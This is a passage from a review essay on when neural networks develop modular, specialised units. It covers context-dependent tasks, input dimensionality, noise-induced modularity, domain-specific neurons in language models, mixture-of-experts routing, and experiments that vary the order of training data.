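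Saha and colleagues found the same contrast when they retrained such networks. They measured how much each unit's activity varied during each of two unrelated tasks, and divided the difference between the two variances by their sum. By this measure, 74 per cent of softplus units specialised in one task, compared with 30 per cent of tanh units. Searching by computer for the best division of the tanh units between the tasks raised the dissociation score only from 0.00 to 0.08. The tasks separated clearly only after a transformation that mixed the units, so the tanh networks had reduced interference mainly by using separate directions of activity for the two tasks.

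The 2019 study also trained networks on the tasks one after another, with a technique that protects earlier learning. Units in those networks had more mixed responses than units in networks that learned all the tasks together. This supports mixed training as a source of modules, but the protective technique may also have contributed to the difference.

Later work put more emphasis on sharing between tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied dynamical motifs, which are patterns of activity over time that recur across tasks. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which uses 15 such tasks, describes these motifs as structures that a network reuses in several tasks. A cluster can carry out a motif, so reuse is compatible with clusters, but it makes the number of tasks a poor predictor of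 the number of modules.

### How the input affects specialisation

*Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) reports the most systematic test of mixed training with a cue. Each example had nine binary variables. Three were relevant to the answer, four were irrelevant, and two showed which of two contexts applied. The network had to sort examples into two classes according to a weighted sum of the relevant variables, with different weights in each context. The context of each example was random.

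Some networks had to learn only one classification in each context, while others had to learn up to 20 at once, with a separate output for each. All had one hidden layer of 200 ReLUs. Training went through 2,000 examples 20 times in batches of 100, for 400 weight updates.

Johnston and Fusi varied how the network received the nine variables. Each variable had its own direction in the low-dimensional input, while every combination of values had its own direction in the high-dimensional input. If the variables were colour and shape, the low-dimensional input would use one signal for red or green and another for square or circle. The high-dimensional input would use four signals, one each for red squares, red circles, green squares and green circles. They also tried blends of the two.

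A unit counted as specialised if it was active in one context and nearly silent in the other. The study also measured whether activity in the two contexts lay in separate subspaces, and whether context separated activity more than other variables did.

| Input | Few classifications per context | Many classifications per context |
|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional | Specialised units | Specialised units |
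| High-dimensional | No separation specific to context | Separate subspaces, shared units |

Whether specialised units appeared depended on the input, not on the number of classifications. They disappeared once the high-dimensional part of the blended input became strong enough. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, again report that specialised units formed only with low-dimensional input.

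Part of the explanation is that each output can only add up the hidden activities, with some weights, and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose the network must report x in context 1 and y in context 2. No weighted sum of x, y and the context cue can do this. For the sum to follow x in context 1 whatever y is, x needs a larger weight than y, but in context 2, y needs the larger weight. Two specialised hidden units solve the problem. If the cue c is 0 in context 1 and 1 in context 2, they can be

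$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x+1-2c), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; y-1+2c)$$

In context 1, h₁ is x + 1 and h₂ is zero. In context 2, h₁ is zero and h₂ is y + 1. The output h₁ + h₂ − 1 is therefore always right.

With high-dimensional input, the network doesn't need this division. Each combination of x, y and context already has its own signal, so a weighted sum can assign the right answer to each one separately.

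Even with low-dimensional input, a single task leaves other options. In the same example, some units could handle the cases where x = 1 and others the cases where x = −1, and each half would then be simple enough for a weighted sum. Additional tasks tend to rule out such alternatives, whereas dividing by context always works. Johnston and Fusi calculated how many alternatives should survive if every task depends on one randomly chosen variable in each context. For three relevant variables, their formula gives

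$$3\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{T}$$

after T tasks, or 2 after one task, 0.4 after five and 0.05 after ten. This explains why more tasks favour separation by context, but it doesn't explain why separate units form. As Johnston and Fusi point out, separate directions within shared units would work equally well.

Johnston and Fusi explain specialised units by how quickly a network learns different solutions. Earlier work had found that a solution with a small initial advantage in learning speed can come to dominate a network, and that the fastest solution for low-dimensional inputs uses specialised units. Johnston and Fusi therefore trained some networks on only the low-dimensional part of each blend and others on only the high-dimensional part. In networks trained on the full blend, specialised units began to disappear at about the point where the high-dimensional part became faster to learn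 from than the low-dimensional part.

Adding irrelevant variables tested the race explanation further. These variables multiply the number of combinations, which slows learning from the high-dimensional part but has little effect on learning from the low-dimensional part. As expected, when there were more irrelevant variables, specialised units persisted in more strongly high-dimensional blends. This makes the race a convincing explanation for specialisation in these small networks.

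The size of the starting weights affected the point at which specialised units disappeared, but didn't otherwise change the pattern. Networks with large starting weights tend towards what *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (2022) calls lazy learning, in which the hidden layer mostly keeps its random responses to the input. With small starting weights, they tend towards rich learning, in which the hidden units come to emphasise the features relevant to the task.

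Johnston and Fusi also tested how quickly trained networks learned a third context, which bears on the MVG claim that modular networks re-adapt faster. When the third context used the same rules as one of the first two, networks trained on low-dimensional input learned it faster. When it had new random rules, networks trained on the highest-dimensional input could learn faster, although this pattern was less consistent. Mixed training thus produced modular networks that adapted quickly to related tasks, even though they had never had to re-adapt during training. But modules didn't make every change easier, which fits Kashtan and Alon's requirement that the goals share sub-tasks.

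### Separable features, small modules and narrow links

Béna and Goodman's networks had two densely wired modules from the start, but this structure didn't guarantee that each module specialised in its own digit. They then varied the data and the network to find what led to specialisation. Each network trained on random pairs of digits under one loss, so any specialisation arose without a change of goal.

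Béna and Goodman varied how likely the two digits in a pair were to be equal, and specialisation disappeared when the digits were strongly correlated. Recognising one digit then reveals much about the other, so there is less to divide between the modules. Specialisation was stronger when the inputs were letters and each module received letters from a different set. A skill learned for one set is then less useful for the other, and a module needs more capacity to handle both.

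Correlation may not be the best general measure of how separable two features are. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations* (2024) develops a theory in which features separate when the combinations of values that occur are spread widely enough, even if the features are not statistically independent. That theory is about how units come to represent features, whereas Béna and Goodman studied how two existing modules divide the work.

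Limited resources also encouraged specialisation, but which resource mattered most depended on the wiring. When each module received only its own digit, information about the other digit could reach it only through the connections between modules, so the number of connections mattered most. When both modules received both digits, they specialised less overall, and the number of units in each module mattered most. Modules began to specialise when they became too small to recognise both digits alone.

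Specialisation also increased when each module's output had to pass through a layer of only five units, and when the modules' outputs were combined in one shared readout. With separate readouts, the network took its answer from the more confident module, and networks often came to rely on one module for most decisions, so that module had to recognise both digits. Béna and Goodman note that this is also a division of labour, since one module produces the answer and the other supplies information, but it counts as low specialisation on their measures.

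The degree of specialisation could also change while a network processed a single example. The modules ran for several time steps. If they had many connections between them, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. In another version, the digits appeared at different times. While only one digit was visible, both modules came to represent it, and the second module switched to representing its own digit only when that digit appeared. A measurement at the last time step can therefore miss a division that existed earlier.

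### A modular task that ordinary training doesn't divide

The strongest evidence against a general tendency to form modules comes from a task that divides perfectly into separate parts. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Daoyuan Qian, Qiyao Liang and Ila Fiete trained networks with four inputs and four outputs. Each output had to be a different nonlinear function of only one input. The inputs varied independently, and the loss function never changed.

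The networks had three hidden layers of 32 units each. An ideal modular network would have four separate channels, but the wiring showed no such channels after ordinary training. The early layers mixed the inputs and the later layers undid the mixing. There are far more ways to mix and unmix the inputs than to keep the channels separate.

Qian and colleagues obtained modules by adding random noise to each unit's activity h during training. The noise had variance σ²|h|^α, where α sets how strongly the variance grows with activity. With α = 0, the variance was the same at every activity level, and no modules formed. With α = 1 or α = 2, the networks developed four groups of units, one for each function. Noise with α = 1 resembles the variability of real neurons.

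For a network with one hidden layer, the noise increases the expected squared error by

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2\sum_j |h_j|^{\alpha}\sum_i W_{ij}^2$$

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to output i. When α = 0, the activity drops out and only an L2 penalty on the weights remains. The two-number example shows how this cost depends on the noise and the inputs. Suppose a linear network has to output both x and y. Its two hidden units can carry x and y separately, or they can carry (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, with weights of the same total size.

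| Noise and inputs | Cost with separate units (ΔL/σ²) | Cost with mixed units (ΔL/σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0, any inputs | 2 | 2 |
| α = 2, x and y both ±1 | 2 | 2 |
| α = 1, x and y both ±1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| α = 1, one input ±1 and the other 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

In this linear example, only the conditions in the last row favour separate units. Qian and colleagues' simulations of linear networks agree with the table where they overlap. Noise with α = 2 produced no modules, but noise with α = 1 produced them when only one input was non-zero at a time. In their nonlinear networks, both kinds of noise produced modules even though all four inputs were present in every example. The nonlinearity therefore matters, although they could calculate its effect only approximately.

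They also replaced the noise with a fixed penalty that multiplies each unit's squared activity by its squared outgoing weights. The penalty produced modules in networks with leaky ReLUs, which pass on a tenth of any negative input, but much less in networks with tanh or sigmoid units, whose output levels off. Tanh networks also formed fewer clusters in the 2019 experiments, but those networks didn't need this penalty, so the cause may be different. Dropout, which randomly silences units during training, also produced modules when it silenced 5 per cent of units at a time. Its effect resembles noise with α = 2.

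Stronger noise separated the channels more clearly but made the outputs less accurate. The penalty also needed a lot of data, because learning that an output doesn't depend on the other inputs takes examples that lie close together in every direction. If one function of one input needs m examples, the number required for D functions grows roughly as D·m^D. With m = 10, that is about 200 examples for two functions and 40,000 for four. A network given the division in advance could learn from about ten.

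Shi and colleagues likewise found only weak specialisation without a penalty on the weights. They scored how much each weight's importance was concentrated on one of their five arithmetic rules. Without a penalty, the median score after 5,000 passes through the data was between 0.28 and 0.38 in all three layers. With a fairly strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the median reached 0.88 in the deepest layer, while the first layer remained mostly shared between rules. A penalty on squared size had much less effect.

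Qian and colleagues also tried a penalty on absolute size, but their networks became sparse without forming clear groups. The two results may be compatible, because Shi and colleagues measured which rules each weight mattered for, while Qian and colleagues looked for groups in the wiring. A weight can matter for only one rule without belonging to a distinct group.

### What the mixture itself contributes

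Johnston and Fusi's networks with low-dimensional inputs formed specialised units without added noise or a penalty. Qian and colleagues' networks also had low-dimensional inputs but needed one or the other, most likely because the two sets of tasks differed. Johnston and Fusi's networks had to apply only one context's rules to each example. The same output had to follow different rules in different contexts, so it helped if some hidden units fell silent when their rule didn't apply. Qian and colleagues' four functions applied to every example and had separate outputs, so no hidden units had to fall silent.

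Other results fit this explanation. The 2019 recurrent networks performed one task per trial, and many formed clusters. The gene networks selected for two patterns also had to produce one pattern at a time, depending on their starting state. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, all five rules applied to every input, and specialisation was weak without a penalty. A direct test would give Qian and colleagues' network a single output and a cue that selects which of the four functions to report.

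If this is right, mixed training produces modules only when the tasks require different treatment of the same information and the input shows which treatment applies. In Johnston and Fusi's experiments, training on more tasks within each context didn't make specialised units more likely. It did make separate subspaces more likely when the input was high-dimensional, but those subspaces shared units.

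The form of the input also affects whether units specialise, because the same mixture of tasks produced specialised units with one form and shared units with another. In a deep network, this form can differ between layers, since later layers receive what earlier layers have computed. The same text or image could therefore be low-dimensional at one layer and high-dimensional at another.

Resource limits seem to matter most when all the tasks apply at once, because no task then requires any units to be inactive. Small modules, few connections, noisy activity or a penalty on the weights can make separation work better than sharing. Without such a limit, nothing in the training of Qian and colleagues' networks favoured separate channels, no matter how clearly the task divided. When tasks apply one at a time, the type of unit can still prevent separation, as it did in most of the 2019 networks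 with saturating units.

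## What shuffled pretraining on many kinds of text does

Mixed training produced specialised units in small networks under two conditions, and text often meets both. The same words are followed by different text in a software manual and in a nature article, and the surrounding words usually show which one it is.

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the corpus. Minimizing this average normally remains the goal throughout pretraining, the long first stage of training.

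### Text as its own context cue

Suppose documents that open with "The shell" are equally likely to be software manuals, where a shell is a program that runs commands, or articles about sea animals. A reader who has seen only those two words can't tell which kind of document it is. Each further word multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities in the two kinds of document.

| Text so far | Probability of the last word in manuals, relative to animal articles | Probability that the text is a manual |
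|---|---|---|
| The shell | – | 50% |
| The shell can | 2 times as high | 67% |
| The shell can open | The same | 67% |
| The shell can open a | 5 times as high | 91% |
| The shell can open a file | 200 times as high | 99.95% |

At every point, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is an average of the domains' own predictions, weighted by these probabilities:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_d P(d \mid x_{<t})\; p_d(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

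Here d is a domain and x_{<t} is the text so far. This is a single fixed function of the text, so one set of weights can suit every domain without changing, just as one network could compute the majority of L, R and c once the retina task had a cue.

The ambiguity at the start of a document also costs very little. For a whole document x from domain d, the weighted average gives a probability of at least P(d)·p_d(x), where P(d) is the domain's share of documents with that opening. Compared with a predictor that knew the domain from the start, the extra loss over the whole document is therefore at most

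$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(d)} \text{ bits}$$

For two equally common domains, this is one bit in total. For a domain with a share of 1 per cent it is 6.6 bits, or less than 0.007 bits per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. By contrast, a network trained on both retina goals without a cue loses a full bit on every image with one object, however long it trains. (The limit applies to an ideal predictor. A real model has finite capacity, so domains can still compete for its weights.)

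Real conflicts remain where the text doesn't show which answer is wanted. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, created such a conflict while fine-tuning language models on competition mathematics. They randomly split a set of problems in half and wrote the answers in each half under a different convention, both correct. Training on the halves one after the other, instead of interleaving them, changed the share of answers that followed one convention by 0.27 and 0.44 on two corpora. When both halves used the same convention, the change was 0.005. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. When Chen and colleagues wrote the convention into each training input, the effect disappeared, as the retina example with a cue would suggest.

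### Three timescales of change

The data change during language-model training on three very different timescales.

| Timescale | What changes | What has to adapt | Do earlier domains return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one document to the next | The domain of the text | The model's activity, with fixed weights | Constantly |
| From one weight update to the next | Small random differences in the mixture | Almost nothing | They never leave |
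| From one training stage to the next | The mixture of data, or the goal | The weights | Seldom as a separate stage |

A document usually stays in one domain for hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the next document may belong to another. In effect, the model switches frequently between goals that share sub-tasks such as grammar and arithmetic. The only difference from MVG is that the weights stay fixed while the model processes a document, so only its activity re-adapts.

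Gradient descent can improve this kind of re-adaptation directly. The loss includes the first tokens of every document, so a model that identifies the domain after five tokens has a lower loss than one that needs 50. Gradient descent gets no such direct signal about how quickly the weights would recover after a change of goal. Russin and colleagues' transformers similarly learned to adapt within an input while training on a fixed set of tasks. But a model doesn't need a separate part for each domain to identify domains quickly, and the formula above works equally well if every neuron contributes to every prediction.

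The mixture of domains barely changes from one weight update to the next, as the sampling calculation showed, so the weights have almost nothing to re-adapt to.

Training in stages does require the weights to change. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) describes pretraining that begins with broad natural-language text and later adds more code, mathematics and tool use. Post-training then often changes the goal, for instance by rewarding correct answers instead of likely next tokens. For the weights, this is the closest match to goals that switch over time.

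Training a language model in stages is a poor match for switching goals because the stages are few and don't repeat, whereas the same goals kept returning in Kashtan and Alon's simulations and in the linear network with fast gates. A model with three training stages has to adapt only twice, and being able to return quickly to the first stage doesn't help because that stage never comes back. Later stages also often keep some of the earlier data, so they change the mixture more than the task.

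A single shift can still affect how a network divides its work, as it did in Bruijns and colleagues' small transformers, but it doesn't require the network to re-adapt repeatedly.

### Domain-specific neurons in ordinary language models

The best evidence of specialisation in language models comes from disabling neurons and measuring which abilities get worse. The neurons in these experiments are hidden units in a transformer's feed-forward layers.

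Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. For each domain, they silenced the 2 per cent of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on it. This raised the loss on that domain by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) in the three models, beyond the rise from silencing the same number of random neurons. These increases mean that the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of between 6 and 29. The average loss on the other domains changed by no more than 0.06 nats.

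This is a clear double dissociation, but Armstrong and colleagues found nothing like it when they applied the same method to academic subjects. They sorted exam questions into quantitative, biomedical, humanities and elementary science groups. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had more than 60 per cent of its activity in one group, whereas 0.65 to 1.14 per cent of neurons passed this threshold for a language or code. Silencing the neurons most selective for one subject also harmed performance on the others. Yet a simple classifier could identify the subject from the models' activity more than 85 per cent of the time. So the models must represent the subject in some form, probably as directions in activity space that involve many neurons.

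Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate neurons form for different kinds of text only when those kinds share few tokens. Chinese and Python have few tokens in common, while biology and physics questions in English share most of theirs. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from finished models and didn't train any to test it. They also used different measures for the two comparisons, with loss on continuous text for languages and code, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions for subjects.

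Silencing the code neurons also lowered accuracy on arithmetic word problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than silencing random neurons did. These figures are uncertain by several points because each condition had 150 problems, but all three models showed the effect. So the neurons that Armstrong and colleagues identified with code seem to do something also needed for mathematics. In that respect, they seem more like the retina network's object detectors, which served both goals, than like a separate subnetwork for one domain.

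Other evidence suggests that neurons can specialise even when texts share most of their tokens. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Silencing the neurons specific to a culture harmed predictions most on text about that culture. Neurons specific to a culture but not to its language accounted for about 76 per cent of that effect. But texts about different cultures contain different names and places, so token differences may explain some of the effect.

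*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* challenges the token explanation more strongly. It covers 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers, estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference, and selected the top 0.1 per cent. They replaced those neurons' activity on one prompt with their activity on the other prompt in the pair.

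This reduced accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by an average of 25.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Physical and social reasoning separated even though both used everyday English. One social reasoning test asked how someone who had just won a competition would feel. Additional checks showed that similar wording didn't fully account for the pattern.

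This may not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding about academic subjects. They selected neurons by their activity, while the larger study selected them by their estimated effect on an answer. A biology question and a physics question can also require the same kind of reasoning, so a model could specialise by type of reasoning without specialising by subject.

The separation was far from complete, and the neurons look more like loose groupings than sealed modules. The overlap between two tasks' top neurons, meaning the number they shared divided by the number in at least one of the two sets, averaged 12.9 per cent within a domain and 3.0 per cent across domains. Random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05 per cent, so even tasks from different domains overlapped about 60 times as much as expected by chance. But two tasks in the same domain had, on average, less than a quarter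 of their top neurons in common.

The researchers attribute the grouping to interference. A detective novel may require logic, social understanding and physical reasoning at the same time, and training on one could damage another if they used the same neurons. This is a reasonable explanation for specialisation under mixed training without any change of goal. But the study examined finished models and didn't compare different training mixtures or orders. It did include a comparison with GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks and separated only language from the rest, but this doesn't isolate the effect of training because GPT-2 is much smaller and was trained on different data.

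### What training adds to an untrained network

Some overlap between the neurons used for different tasks exists before training, because similar inputs produce similar activity even with random weights. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a model with 410 million parameters from scratch and applied the same kind of neuron analysis at every step. Two of their tasks tested whether a noun agreed with a word such as "this" or "these", one with regular nouns and the other with irregular ones. In the untrained network, these tasks already shared 15.3 per cent of their top neurons, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance.

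Training then raised the overlap much further, in two sudden jumps, to 53 to 61 per cent at around step 80. Every batch came from the same mixed stream of text, so no switch of domain caused the jumps. The physical-reasoning tasks, on which the model had not yet begun to improve, shared hardly any more neurons with each other than with tasks from other domains.

This suggests that specialisation develops as a model learns a skill, without any goal switches. The evidence is limited because it comes from two runs, covers only the very beginning of training and relies mainly on two almost identical tasks. The result also makes the lack of untrained controls in the larger ablation studies more important. An untrained network has no abilities to lose, so the selective damage must depend on training, but some of the overlap between tasks may not depend on it.

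### Models with built-in experts

Mixture-of-experts models need separate treatment because their designers divide them into structural modules before training starts. Each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Training determines whether the experts come to serve different domains.

The use of experts often doesn't follow domains closely. An earlier analysis of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, concluded that routing followed syntax more than topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeats that analysis on a newer model. For most pairs of an expert and a source, the source's share of the expert's tokens was no larger than its share of the whole corpus.

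Routing may also be a poor guide to what an expert does. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) cites work in which no measure of routing predicted how much damage removing an expert would cause. In the paper's own preregistered causal test, on a model with 218 billion parameters, most of the apparent modularity disappeared when the researchers varied the text, the measure and the statistical threshold.

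Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found a clearer division among the neurons inside the experts. They scored each neuron by its activity, the size of its output weights and the weight the router gave its expert, then selected the top 6.25 per cent for each domain. In six models, sets from two text samples in the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent, and sets from different domains by 15 to 24 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for random sets.

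Neurons important for only one domain tended to gather in certain experts, but those experts also served other domains. This may explain why studies of whole experts disagree. Even within the same subject area or language, the sets of important neurons for multiple-choice questions and free-form text overlapped by only about 35 per cent, so some apparent specialisation by domain may be specialisation by format.

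Zhou and colleagues also compared each saved version of a model with the next. In pretraining, the rank correlation between neurons' importance in the two versions was typically 0.84 to 0.94, so the division kept changing even though the data came from a mixture. In post-training, it was 0.997 to 0.998, which suggests that post-training barely reorganises the neurons, even though it changes the goal the most. But post-training may move the weights less between saved versions, so the correlations don't show which kind of training would reorganise the neurons more for the same change in weights.

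Mixed training can also produce domain experts if designers add a constraint. In *EMO* (2026), the router chooses a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document has to use experts from that pool. Because a document usually stays within one domain, this encourages groups of experts to specialise by domain without domain labels, even though the weights aren't trained on one domain at a time.

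### Experiments that change the order of domains

A direct test would train every model on the same text, vary only the order of the domains, and measure modularity. Several experiments have used the same text and varied only the order, but they measured performance instead of modularity.

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained models from scratch on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens of each language. In one condition, small batches of the two languages alternated throughout. In another, the models finished training on the first language before starting the second. Models trained on one language at a time were slightly better at the second language but forgot nearly everything about the first. They didn't forget the first language if it stayed in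 the mixture during the second stage. The study measured prediction, grammar and language understanding, and had no condition in which training switched back and forth between long blocks of each language.

Rukhovich and colleagues also kept the total data fixed, and usually found lower loss on whichever language had the larger share at the end of training. Baumann and colleagues' block-length experiment came closest to covering the full range of schedules. Both groups measured loss but didn't report whether different neurons came to serve different domains.

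The differences between orders can be very small. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) compares three orders of the same warm-up data and reports overall perplexities, a measure of prediction error, of 7.67, 7.69 and 7.70. Chen and colleagues' repeated runs show that differences between orders can also be unreliable. Their largest difference between two orders of the same skills was 6.2 percentage points of accuracy, but two repeats gave differences of 1.0 point in the same direction and 1.5 points in the other. Interleaving two skills had a more consistent advantage over training on them in blocks, averaging 4.8 points, and 76 per cent of that advantage came from not forgetting the skill trained first.

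In some other experiments, more than the order changed:

- *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) compares "simultaneous" and "sequential" training. The simultaneous models trained on 75 per cent first-language text overall, compared with 50 per cent for the sequential ones, and both kinds began with the first language alone.
- Harwani and Zheng trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, then mostly on English. Models that started with something other than English ended with a higher loss on English, but they had also trained on less of it.
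- *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reordered a fixed sample of the Pile by difficulty. This also changed when each source appeared, because code was among the easiest text. The outcomes included the noise in the gradients and the structure of the weight matrices, but not modularity.

Harwani and Zheng did measure which units their networks used, but only in small image classifiers. They trained networks on images with random labels, then mainly on correctly labelled ones, and compared the most active units in the two phases. These sets generally overlapped less in wider networks. A network with spare capacity may therefore use different units for a new task after a single change of data, without repeated switching. However, they measured only activity and didn't remove the units to see which task the network got worse at.

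In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) compared the internal activity of a small language model before and after its training data changed from English to German or Finnish. The activity for English sentences stayed similar in both transformer layers, but changed so much in the input layer that the similarity became negative. They had one run per condition and no model trained on both languages together, so the result is weak evidence about how the order of training data affects the division of work within the model.

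In the closest neuron-level study, *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained each model on English and one of 15 other languages. They added English at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of the 64,000 training steps, and kept the other language in the mixture. They then identified the neurons that responded most strongly to grammatical English, and used untrained networks to account for overlap from the starting weights.

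Models whose other languages had similar grammar were more likely to use the same neurons for English when English was added later, but not when both languages were present from the start. With the later start, the correlations between neuron overlap and grammatical distance were about −0.23 to −0.26. Earlier training influenced which neurons the models used for a later language. But the models that started English later also saw less English text. The measure compared neurons between models, so it didn't show whether English and the other language used separate neurons within one model.

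Post-training experiments have the same gap. *When Domains Interact* (2026) compares sequential and mixed reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers, on mathematics, science and puzzles. Mixing mathematics and science reduced the harm from a bad training order, but the reported results cover accuracy rather than modularity.

Repeated returns to the same data have had even less attention. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) trained four pretrained models of different sizes on the same 100 documents several times. Their average loss on each upcoming document was lower when the order stayed the same in every round than when it was reshuffled. The models adapted to one document after another and then returned to them all, which is much closer to switching training than ordinary pretraining is. The study shows that models can benefit from a predictable sequence, but this isn't evidence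 for or against modularity.

No experiment on text seems to have kept the data fixed, changed only the order of domains and measured modularity. Researchers could apply Armstrong and colleagues' ablations to models from Baumann and colleagues' block-length experiment. The models compared would need similar losses on every domain, because if a model has forgotten German, we can't tell whether it would have kept German and English in separate neurons.

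### Two tempting inferences

Kashtan and Alon's explanation of how MVG produces modules can't apply directly to networks whose weights never have to re-adapt to a new goal. This includes the recurrent networks cited in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026), which trained on randomly mixed trials with a cue for the current task. Salatiello nevertheless writes that Kashtan and Alon's result may explain why training on several tasks produced modules in these networks and in image networks. The variety of text in pretraining makes it tempting to explain specialised neurons in language models by MVG in a similar way.

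Diverse text, like MVG, supplies many demands with shared sub-tasks. In the linear model, pooling the data from two such goals was enough to produce a modular matrix, without any switching. Something similar could happen in language models. Modularity could also arise there because different kinds of reasoning interfere with each other, as the study of 46 tasks proposes. Both explanations depend on which demands the network has to meet together, not on one demand replacing another over time.

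Specialised neurons found after mixed training can't show that switching goals produces modules, or that it would produce more or fewer of them. But they do show that language models can develop specialised neurons without frequent changes of goal, so finding such neurons is no reason to look for a hidden form of switching in the shuffled batches.

Even this conclusion relies partly on models trained in more than one stage. Armstrong and colleagues and the study of 46 tasks both used instruction-tuned models, which had been through post-training and perhaps changes in the data mixture as well. Li and Li's model is a cleaner case because it was trained on a single stream from the start, but it is much smaller and less developed. Zhou and colleagues found that post-training barely changed the ranking of neurons, which also makes it less likely that the later stages created the specialisation,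 at least in mixture-of-experts models.
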